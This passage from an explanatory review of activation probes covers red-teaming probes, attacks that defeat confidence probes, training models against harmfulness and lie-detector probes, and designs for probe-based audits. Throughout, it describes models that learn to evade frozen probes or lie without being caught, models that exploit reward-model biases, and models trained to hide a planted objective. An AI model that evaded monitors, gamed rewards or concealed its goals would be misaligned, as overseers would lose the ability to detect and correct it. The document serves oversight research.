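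The later system, which uses probes in both stages, went through more than 1,700 hours of human red teaming. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how often attacks got past the probe alone. Measuring that requires recording the score at each stage.

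### Mistakes that red teaming can find

A developer can't tell from a miss rate what to fix. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, looked for the kinds of mistakes a probe makes. Their probe detects high-stakes conversations, which could lead to serious harm or large benefits. It had an average AUROC of 0.91 on datasets outside its training distribution.

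The red teaming was black-box, meaning the attacking language model had no access to the probe's weights or activations. It proposed conversations and received feedback on which ones fooled the probe, while a second language model judged whether each conversation was actually high-stakes. The attacker looked for misses and false alarms in separate runs.

With GPT-5 as the attacker, 8% of attempts to cause a miss succeeded in the first round, and 64% succeeded in the second half of the rounds. For false alarms, the figures were 20% and 88%. Three open-weight models did much worse, though all found some failures. These percentages measure how well the attacker learned to fool the probe, so they don't predict error rates on real traffic, where few people write conversations to fool it.

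The failures fell into recognisable kinds:

| Kind of mistake | What misled the probe |
|---|---|
| Miss | Consequential administrative work, such as a problem with hospital equipment, described in a bland and procedural tone |
| Miss | A serious personal matter that the user only hints at |
| False alarm | A trivial purchase with alarming legal boilerplate |
| False alarm | A financial crisis or similar event that the text clearly labels as a fictional exercise |
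| False alarm | Emergency-room patients asking about practical matters such as the wi-fi |

In most of these cases, the probe seems to respond to high-stakes vocabulary and tone rather than to the consequences. That would also explain its good AUROC, since the two usually occur together.

The attacker was also asked to stay within particular scenarios when testing a smaller model's probe. In one scenario, where a misaligned AI agent dealt with an employee of the company that runs it, GPT-5 succeeded in 89% of its attempts to make the probe miss a high-stakes input but only 3% of its attempts to cause a false alarm. The probe rarely raised an alarm in this scenario, even when the judge considered the stakes high. These figures come from single runs, and results varied a lot between runs. On the larger model's probe, one attacker had a 78% success rate in one run and found no misses in two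 others. A single run that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a probe is sound, and Blandfort and Graham recommend several short runs over one long one.

The labels are another source of error. Blandfort and Graham disagreed with the judge's decision to label a user's trouble updating the address on an investment account as high-stakes, so some apparent probe failures may be the judge's mistakes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also takes its labels from a language model, and leaves unlabelled passages out of both training and evaluation. If that model tends to leave ambiguous passages unlabelled, the probe's measured error rates will be lower than its error rates on all traffic.

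Blandfort and Graham left retraining on the failures to future work. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) took a similar step with probes that detect instructions planted in the material an AI agent reads. These probes could pass the standard test by tracking how far the conversation had progressed and how much text the agent had just read. Training on matched harmless examples, including runs of the same tasks without a planted instruction, removed most of their reliance on these cues in familiar applications. In new applications it still reduced false alarms, but how many attacks the probes caught depended on the model and the threshold. The study didn't test attacks optimised against the probes.

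### When robustness costs accuracy

Refitting the typo probe did not worsen its performance on clean text, but the typos were random. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained probes against changes aimed at the probes themselves. Their models answer questions about images, and the probes predict whether an answer is correct. A deployed system could use such a confidence score to decide when to pass a question to a person.

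The attacker could change each colour value in the image by at most 8 steps out of 255, and the model's answer had to stay the same. In the worst case, the attacker also knew which answers were correct, and lowered the confidence in those while raising it in the wrong ones. Across four models and three benchmarks, this attack pushed the AUROC of existing confidence measures below 0.5 in 83 of 84 cases, meaning that they tended to give wrong answers more confidence than correct ones.

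Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to fix this by training new probes on the models' frozen activations, with a penalty for changing their output under attack:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{h'} \left| p(h') - p(h) \right|\right]$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probe's output on the original activation, and $h'$ ranges over a set of activations from attacked images. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability. The table gives the AUROC on clean images and under attack at three values of $\beta$, for one random seed. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, and VQAv2 has more general questions about images.

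| Model and benchmark | Clean, $\beta = 0.3$ | Clean, $\beta = 3$ | Clean, $\beta = 10$ | Attacked, $\beta = 0.3$ | Attacked, $\beta = 3$ | Attacked, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, POPE | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.629 | 0.061 | 0.103 | 0.385 |
| LLaVA, POPE | 0.818 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.290 | 0.190 | 0.544 |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 0.754 | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.209 | 0.426 | 0.521 |
| Gemma, VQAv2 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.670 | 0.238 | 0.540 | 0.537 |

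On Gemma and POPE, raising the AUROC under attack from 0.061 to 0.385 cut the clean AUROC from 0.865 to 0.629. An AUROC of 0.385 is still worse than having no probe, because a probe that gives every answer the same confidence has no penalty and an AUROC of 0.5, with or without an attack.

Before training, the researchers decided that a probe would succeed only if its AUROC was above 0.55 under attack and its clean AUROC was higher than the answer's wording alone would predict. No probe met both criteria in any of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The closest was the probe for LLaVA on POPE, whose AUROC under attack averaged 0.536 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.008.

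A small example shows why a probe on frozen activations can face this trade-off. Let $z$ be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and suppose the activation has two entries. The first is always $2z$, but an attack can move it by up to 5. The second equals $z$ for 70% of the examples of each class and $-z$ for the rest, and no attack can move it. The probe computes $a$ times the first entry plus the second, and predicts a correct answer if the result is positive:

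| Weight $a$ on the first entry | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | 100% | 0% |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | 70% | 0% |
| Below 1/3, but not negative | 70% | 70% |

To resist the attack, the probe has to give almost no weight to the first entry, which is its best evidence. Using a nonlinear function of the first entry doesn't help, because an attack can change that entry from 2 to −2, the other class's value. If the attack can make activations from the two classes identical, no function of the activation can tell them apart.

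The same conflict occurs when researchers train whole networks. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews earlier work that attributes the conflict to features that predict the label well on clean inputs but change under small perturbations. Unlike a whole network, which can learn different features, a probe can only use those that the frozen network computes.

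The steepness of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy depends on whether the activation contains other evidence that the attack can't easily change. On Gemma and VQAv2, raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 3 more than doubled the AUROC under attack without lowering the clean AUROC. This result comes from only one seed, but it fits the failure to meet the bar better than it fits a rule that every gain in robustness reduces accuracy.

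The study also didn't test defences that retrain the image encoder or any other part of the models, or confidence measures that compare several answers to the same question. In eleven of the twelve settings, the attack used during training was weaker than the one used for evaluation, so a larger training budget might have produced more robust probes. In the twelfth, LLaVA on VQAv2, the probe trained with the full budget also failed to meet the required standard.

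At least one probe has resisted attacks better. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a safety probe to steer an image generator and reports that the share of inappropriate images stayed low under adaptive attacks, including one aimed directly at the probe. That test measured the final images, whereas the confidence study measured the probe's ranking while the answer stayed fixed. An attack on the generator must fool the probe and also produce an inappropriate image, which may be harder.

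Another option is to change the activations the probe reads. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains the network to produce similar activations for a clean prompt and an altered version of it. This made several open-weight reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks and planted instructions. In the small example, this would mean training the network so that attacks move the first entry less, and the probe could then rely on that entry again. But a probe fitted to the old activations may not work on the new ones, so a tester would have to refit it and repeat the tests.

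## Testing what happens when a model is trained on a probe's score

A developer with a probe for harmful or dishonest text can also train the model to lower the probe's score, hoping the model's behaviour will improve too. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which language models learned to evade activation probes. But in some cases, training on probe scores has made models less harmful and more honest.

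The hiring network reads CVs that it cannot change, so training can only erase, shift or re-encode gender in its activations. A language model writes the text that the probe scores, so training can also lower the score by changing what the model writes. The probe's score falls in all the cases below, so a tester needs other measurements to tell them apart:

| What training changed | Behaviour, judged without the probe | Fresh probe fitted to labelled text |
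|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Improves | Still works |
| Where the activation holds the feature | Stays bad | Still works |
| How the activation encodes the feature | Stays bad | Fails, if it can't read the new form |
| The wording of bad responses | Stays bad | Works on the old examples but may miss the new wording |

### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen and updated probes on two models that readily answer harmful requests. The models are a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct edited to stop it refusing and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which was never trained to refuse.

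The researchers fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign responses from an existing dataset. At each of up to 50 training steps, the model wrote its own replies to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probes scored every token of those replies at one layer. The gradient then passed back through the probes to the model's weights. The objective was:

$$L = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

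Here $T$ is the set of tokens, and $z_k(h_t)$ is probe $k$'s score for $h_t$, the activation of token $t$. A positive score means "harmful". Some runs used one probe ($K = 1$), and others used 16 at once, any of which could flag a token.

The first term is a hinge loss. With one probe, a token with a score of 0.5 contributes 1.5, a token at −0.4 contributes 0.6, and a token at −1.2 contributes nothing. This term therefore stops lowering a token's score once the score reaches −1.

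The second term is a KL penalty, which limits how far the model's output probabilities move from the original model's. The researchers applied it only to answers to harmless instructions, so it protects the model's ordinary abilities without preserving its harmful answers.

The updated probes trained further after every change to the model, using the same 1,500 labelled responses but the model's new activations. In a third set of runs, the researchers discarded the probes each time and fitted new ones from scratch. The table gives the harmfulness of the models' replies to 40 new requests, which a language model graded from 0 to 1:

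| Probes used in training | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One linear probe, refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the hinge loss went to zero while the models continued to give harmful answers. Using 16 nonlinear probes instead of one linear probe didn't help. Refitting the probes made far more difference than adding more of them or making them nonlinear.

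The frozen probes failed because training shifted the activations of harmful and benign replies together in the direction that lowered the score, until the harmful ones crossed the boundary. Suppose harmful replies start with a score of +2 and benign ones with −2. If training lowers every score by 3, they end up at −1 and −5. The hinge loss is now zero and the probe flags nothing, but the two groups are as far apart as before. An updated probe would move its boundary to about −3, so the shift would no longer hide the harmful replies. In the experiment, the updated probes also had to rotate, by up to about 90° from their original direction.

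A model may still re-encode a feature even if the probe is updated. In the earlier worked example, re-encoding gave a lower loss than erasure because the task needed the feature. In this study, however, nothing in the objective rewarded harmful answers, so the model could lower its loss by no longer giving them, which may explain much of the success. A tester should therefore check whether any other part of a model's training rewards the behaviour that the probe penalises.

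### What fresh probes found afterwards

After training with updated probes, the researchers fitted fresh linear probes to the selected models. At the best layer, the AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.87 on Mistral, compared with 0.88 before training, and 0.87 to 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.89. The feature was therefore still linearly readable after training, even when the probes used in training were nonlinear.

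Fresh probes did just as well on the models trained with frozen probes, and those models still gave harmful answers. A high AUROC from a fresh probe is therefore evidence that a monitor can still read the feature, but not that training improved the behaviour.

The researchers also tested the fresh probes on responses from existing datasets or from the original model, not on the trained model's own replies. This may partly explain the probes' success, since training acted on the model's activations as it wrote, and much less directly on how it represented other harmful text. In one example, the trained model answered a request about bombs with a harmless dessert recipe, and a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable, but a probe that had only learned alarming vocabulary would give the same result.

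*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) ran this kind of training for longer. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it tended to score harmful answers below safe ones. Reversing its output would give 0.70, while refitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. The training used a probe at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so switching to the original probe at another affected layer would not have restored the lost accuracy.

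The original probe deteriorated in the runs where training could change the activations directly through it. The study also found that a feature's direction can move while the original probe remains accurate, so a tester should measure that probe's error rates instead of inferring them from the angle between the original and new probes.

### Fewer harmful answers, but few refusals

The hinge loss penalises harmful text without specifying what the model should write instead. In the models selected after training with updated probes, at most 1% of replies to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Some replies changed the subject or reinterpreted the request. For example, the trained Llama model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other replies looked like compliance but contained nothing usable.

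Many replies, especially from Mistral, were garbled text such as repeated phrases or strings of numbers. Such text counts as harmless, so the 0.01 in the table does not mean that the model had learned to refuse properly. The models kept at least 95% of their average score on three tests of general ability and rarely refused harmless requests, so the damage was concentrated where the KL penalty didn't apply.

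The improvements also held up against two standard jailbreak methods, but the attackers did not adapt those methods to the probe training, so the researchers don't claim that the models are secure. Further training on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness score of one probe-trained Llama model from 0.09 to 0.83, while the same training left the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct at 0.12. Developers who fine-tune a probe-trained model for an unrelated purpose should repeat the safety tests.

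The results for honesty were better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, with updated probes for dishonesty at 16 layers. They then tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. For example, the original model agreed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* existed, but on request it wrote an article with invented evidence that the animal was a hoax, whereas the trained model challenged the premise.

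The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with several linear ones. The replies stayed coherent. With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of four or five percentage points. The researchers also used these prompts to choose the most honest checkpoint, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. They report no frozen-probe runs for honesty, so the comparison between frozen and updated probes covers only harmfulness.

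A fresh linear probe for dishonesty had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on data like its training data, about the same as before the models were trained. A probe was much worse at detecting the lies in MASK, even on the original model, where its AUROC was 0.73. On the trained models, it was slightly lower, at 0.69 to 0.72.

### Lie detectors that only label data

A probe can also influence training without passing a gradient to the model. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a probe to label preference data, pairs of responses with one marked as better. Each of the 65,000 examples contains background for an AI assistant, a question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

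They assumed that cheap human labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth, while expensive ones prefer the truth. A linear probe, fitted to 5% of the data, decides which responses go to the expensive labellers. The experiment simulated both groups with fixed rewards. If $R_d$ is the reward for the lie and $R_t$ the reward for the truthful answer, the simulated labeller prefers the lie with probability

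$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_d}}{e^{R_d} + e^{R_t}}$$

| Response | Reward | Chance of being preferred to the truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | +2 | 73% |
| Truthful answer | +1 | – |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 | 12% |

The paper gives 5% for a detected lie, but its rewards imply $1/(1 + e^2)$, or 12%, which is also what Hollinsworth and colleagues give for the same rewards. A figure of 5% would need a reward gap of about 3, which is the gap between the two kinds of lie.

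These rewards are designed to leave an incentive to deceive. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie earns $2 - 3t$, while the truth always earns 1. A model that can't tell which lies will be caught therefore earns more by telling the truth whenever $t$ is above one third. At a true positive rate of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1, so a model that still lies most of the time must have learned something about which lies escape detection.

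Several models did learn this when Cundy and Gleave trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score well relative to the others. A separate reward model, trained on the labelled pairs, supplied the scores. Cundy and Gleave identified three factors that determined whether the trained model was honest:

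- **The detector's true positive rate.** Below about 70% to 75%, GRPO produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers. A detector that caught 95% of lies led to a model that lied in 8%.
- **Exploration.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the fixed pairs, so the model doesn't try out answers of its own. It kept deception under 25% at realistic true positive rates.
- **The KL penalty.** With a true positive rate near 70%, a strong penalty brought GRPO's deception rate towards zero, while a weak one gave about 90% undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

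DPO still gave the model an incentive to lie, even though it led to a lower rate of lying. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, the rewards make the labeller prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers. The model seems to have learned roughly how often the labels favour lies, but not how to target the detector's mistakes.

The detector in this study always read the original model's activations, so changes to the new model's activations couldn't affect the detector's score unless they also changed the text. The new model therefore evaded the detector by changing its wording rather than how its activations encoded deception. The study shows how training can find a detector's blind spots, but it doesn't test whether a model can hide deception from a probe on its own activations.

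The scores still contained some evidence of deception. One GRPO model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all its answers scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught many of the lies but also raised more false alarms. Testers can see this only if they keep the whole distribution of scores, not just the number of alarms.

### Reading a network that training leaves unchanged

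Other projects have also used a probe on one network while training another. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) addresses sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers fitted a probe to the activations of a reward model as it processed another model's answers, then combined the probe's score with the usual reward.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce false claims by the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. When one probe flagged a claim as doubtful, the model could maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes rewarded good retractions and corrections. During training, the reward probes read the original model's activations. They were about 90 times cheaper to run than the language model with web search that had supplied their labels.

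The full system was 58% less likely to make false claims, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer of them in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Most of the improvement therefore depends on still running the probes after training, so the 58% is not the effect of training on a probe's score alone.

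A probe's design can matter as much as the network it reads. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies models that earn rewards by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In early experiments, simple linear probes were very sensitive to response length and became unreliable as responses grew longer during training. The researchers switched to an attention-based design from Kramár and colleagues. A tester can check for this problem by plotting the probe's score against response length throughout training.

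### Larger models and different data

A larger model may represent lies more clearly, which helps the detector, but a larger reward model may also learn more accurately which lies the detector misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore repeated the lie-detector experiment on models from the Llama 3 family with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They adjusted the KL penalty during each run so that all the models moved about the same distance from their starting points.

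When the detector caught 99% of lies in the labelled data, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend held at true positive rates of 80% and above. Qwen 3 models showed a similar but noisier decline at high true positive rates.

The figures of 34% and 14% are undetected lies as a share of all the model's answers, including truthful ones, so they are not the detector's miss rates. A lie counted as undetected if it scored below 0.999, whatever threshold the researchers had used in training, so the training threshold might have caught some of these lies.

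Better detectors explain only part of the improvement. In a regression, the final deception rate depended both on how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies and on how often the model lied undetected before reinforcement learning. Larger models lied less at that stage, which helped to offset their better reward models. This also explains why a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, can help if that starting point is honest.

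The detectors worked less well when their training data didn't match the data they labelled. Detectors trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers as lies at high true positive rates. Detectors fitted to MASK had false positive rates above 30% on Qwen models when they caught 90% of lies.

False positives mainly raised costs in this setup because they sent truthful answers to expensive labellers. A cheaper variant penalised every flagged answer, including truthful ones. Cundy and Gleave had seen signs that this increased deception again when the detector's true positive rate was above 90%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no significant increase, even with a detector from another dataset that flagged about half of the truthful answers. An operator still could not accept such a detector as a live monitor, even if it worked in training.

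Refitting the probe on the trained model's activations barely changed the rate of undetected lies. This is consistent with the model evading the probe by changing how it words its lies, since even a refitted probe may not recognise a kind of lie that is missing from its training data.

### Choosing less toxic replies or penalising the activation

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested both kinds of training on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. In the first, the original model wrote five replies to a toxic comment, a probe picked the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. In the second, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a frozen probe penalised its activations, with the gradient passing through the probe. The second method might let a developer train on unfiltered social media without making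 the model much more toxic.

The table compares both with similar training that used no probe. A text classifier judged which replies were toxic:

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of the original probes | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |
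| Imitating toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Imitating toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Imitating toxic comments, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. DPO reduced this whether a probe or a classifier chose the pairs. The penalty had little effect, and the difference between 38% and 35% is well within the sampling error for 100 prompts. Fresh probes worked well after the penalised training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the penalty mostly lowered all the scores without changing their order, which is the same kind of failure seen with the frozen harmfulness probes.

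Surprisingly, fresh probes did worst after training without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish them. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they ran each condition with only one random seed and the measurements varied a lot during training. If the result holds up, avoiding probes during training doesn't guarantee that they will work afterwards.

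### The dispute over the "most forbidden technique"

Training on interpretability tools is controversial because a model may learn to evade the tools without behaving any better, and those tools may later be needed to audit it. Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 post "The Most Forbidden Technique" gave the practice its nickname. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes the post's position as a categorical rule against using interpretability signals in training.

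A reply, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, explains the rule by analogy with natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that the tools detect, while other training produces new ones, so after many rounds the bad behaviours that remain are those the tools miss. The reply would allow such training under certain conditions, such as requiring a company to make the earlier version of the model as widely available as the new one.

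Neel Nanda argues for this research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (2026), partly in response to criticism of Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad and colleagues work. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example.

Nanda points out that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's outputs but forbid it for its internals. Internals might also reveal things that outputs don't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. Nanda is unsure whether training on internals would benefit the most advanced models, and argues that researchers should find out.

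Commenters on the post replied that auditors need a detector that has been kept out of training. Anthropic compares its outermost oversight to a test set for the same reason. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, so others may still work if linear probes fail, and that no one has yet shown that interpretability works as a test set.

The experiments support Mowshowitz's concern in two cases. Frozen probes stopped flagging harmful answers that the models continued to give, and GRPO with a weak lie detector produced models that lied most of the time without being caught. But the absolute version of the rule doesn't fit the rest of the evidence. Training with updated probes reduced harmful answers and made a model more honest, and fresh linear probes could still detect both features.

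None of these experiments tests the natural-selection argument, which concerns behaviours that emerge over many rounds and that nobody has labelled. The researchers trained against one known behaviour at a time, usually for a short period, and had labelled examples they could use to fit a fresh probe.

Nanda's more specific predictions have had mixed success. Nanda guessed that a fresh probe would probably still work after a model was trained against a frozen one, and for harmfulness it did. Nanda was also less worried about methods that use the probe's score without passing a gradient through it. The decline of the original probe in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* supports this view for activations. But Cundy and Gleave show that a model can learn to evade a detector without any gradient from it. They recommend keeping a separate monitor out of the labelling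 process to check for this.

Nanda's view differs from the 2026 results mainly on updated probes. Nanda expects regular refitting to make the training more effective, but considers it riskier than using a frozen probe because it pressures the model to become unreadable to every probe of that type. Refitting did make the training more effective for harmfulness. There is little evidence so far for the added risk, since linear probes fitted after 400 updates still worked. The only hint of it came from the runs that refitted probes from scratch at every step, where harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers.

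## Judging a probe-based audit

Suppose an auditor trains a probe to detect evaluation awareness in a model, and the probe works on new prompts. If the same kind of probe fails when trained on shuffled labels, the activations contain information that predicts evaluation awareness. The auditor still has to rule out a correlated cue, and to edit the activations to see whether the model uses the information, but another probe's failure would not overturn the finding. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that these probes, trained on these data, did not detect the property at these layers. Someone may later find it with a different probe, as the BlueDot solvers did with "country".

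### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how often the probe would raise no alarm on a model that does have the feature. Take an invented case in which each model gets a single verdict. Before testing, the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the feature. The probe flags 95% of models with the feature and 1% of models without it. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives

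$$\Pr(\text{feature} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.99} \approx 0.6\%$$

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the feature, and 5 of those 100 pass. Of the other 900, 891 pass. So 5 of the 896 models that pass have the feature.

Now suppose developers have trained half the models with the feature to pass this probe, so that it flags those only 1% of the time. About 52 of the 100 now pass, and the chance that a passing model has the feature rises to 52 in 943, or 5.5%. The auditor sees the same clean result in both cases. The table varies the share of models with the feature that developers have trained to pass:

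| Share trained to pass | Chance of the feature after a clean result | Chance of the feature after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 84% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, a flag still raises the chance from 10% to 84%, but a clean result only roughly halves it. In the last row, the probe flags both kinds of model equally often, so neither result changes the chance.

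Improving the probe would hardly help here. If it caught every model not trained against it, the 5.5% would fall only to 5.3%. If evidence lowered the estimated share trained to pass from 50% to 10%, the figure would fall to 1.6%. The auditor would therefore gain more from learning how the developer trained the model. A frozen probe can stop working even when the developer didn't mean to deceive anyone, for example after training intended to make a model less harmful.

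A second probe may not help much either, because two linear probes can miss a feature for the same reason, and then the second clean result adds nothing. If two probes with these error rates failed independently, two clean results would reduce the 10% to 0.03%.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor can make a clean result more informative in six steps:

1. Write down the claim before testing, including the layers, the prompts, the alarm threshold and the result that would count against it. "No linear or quadratic probe at these layers predicts evaluation awareness on these prompts" is a claim that probes can test. "The model behaves in tests as it does in use" also needs evidence about behaviour.
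2. Obtain the model's weights and training records. With the weights, the auditor can fit new probes and edit activations. The records show whether the developer used a probe's score in a loss, in a reward, to label data or to choose a checkpoint. All four matter, because a model can learn to evade even a lie detector that only labels its training data.
3. Keep the audit probes, and the data used to fit them, from the developer. This prevents training against these particular probes. It doesn't prevent training against linear probes in general, for which a developer needs only a similar dataset.
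4. Fit fresh probes of several kinds at several layers, and measure them on examples that played no part in fitting or choosing them. Fresh probes can find a feature that has moved, and nonlinear ones can find some features that have changed form.
5. Run the same procedure on models with a planted feature and on similar models without it. The first group shows how often the procedure misses the feature, and the second shows how often it raises false alarms.
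6. Look for behavioural evidence that doesn't depend on the probes, such as whether the model acts differently when a prompt looks less like a test. This can reveal a problem that every probe has missed.

The fifth step is the most laborious, but without it the 95% in the example is a guess.

### Planted features as positive controls

A model with a planted feature is a positive control: the auditor knows that the right answer is a flag. If the procedure misses a share $m$ of such models and the controls are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ controls is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

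$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 30 controls and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 10%. Supporting a true positive rate of 95% takes about 60 controls with no misses. The same arithmetic gives Gao's 59 negative examples for a false positive rate.

Few auditors have 60 planted models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) may be the largest public collection for this purpose. It has 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. If a procedure flagged all 56, the formula would put the miss rate below about 5%. But the 56 results would not be independent, because the models share a base model and there are four versions of each behaviour. Counting each behaviour once gives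 $n = 14$ and a bound of 19%.

The four versions show how much a control's training matters. The researchers planted each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either using only examples of evasive answers or also penalising confessions. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

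Averaged over the tools, the agent made at least one correct guess in 51.3% of runs on the easiest version (documents, no penalty for confessions) and 22.2% on the hardest (demonstrations, with the penalty). An auditor who tested the tools only on the easiest models would expect more than twice the success they would get on the hardest. Since any of the agent's ten guesses could count as a success, these figures also don't show how often it would wrongly accuse a model.

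Five of the tools read or edited the model's activations. On the easiest version, they raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained with the penalty they lowered it by almost four points. None was a probe fitted to labelled examples of the behaviour, so the results are evidence of how well an agent uses a model's internals rather than of how often probes err.

The $3/n$ bound applies only to features like the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, so a behaviour spread more widely through the model could be harder to find. In the worst case, a network could contain a feature in a form that no feasible test would detect.

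### Testing a deception probe with few examples

An auditor may have only a handful of confirmed examples of the behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fitted probes for spam and dishonesty to between one and ten positive examples. Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty.

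They also had a language model write additional spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Increasing them ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, possibly because the probes learned the language model's style.

These results make it easier to fit a probe, but an auditor with few examples still can't measure the probe's miss rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim had separate, balanced test sets. If an auditor held back five positive examples and the probe caught them all, the auditor could rule out only miss rates above 45%.

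A test of a deception probe also needs labels for what the model believes. If a model gives the wrong completion year for the Eiffel Tower, it may be lying or mistaken. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore used only the questions from the honesty benchmark MASK that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally. Without that filter, a probe could score well by detecting questions the model finds difficult.

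### A search for a hidden objective

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise, the auditors knew only that something was wrong with the model, not which feature to test for. A red team had used model-written documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 fictional biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the documents said that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. The red team then trained Claude to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. Claude exploited the held-out biases too, so it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. It readily admitted this objective when asked, so the red team also trained it to stop admitting it.

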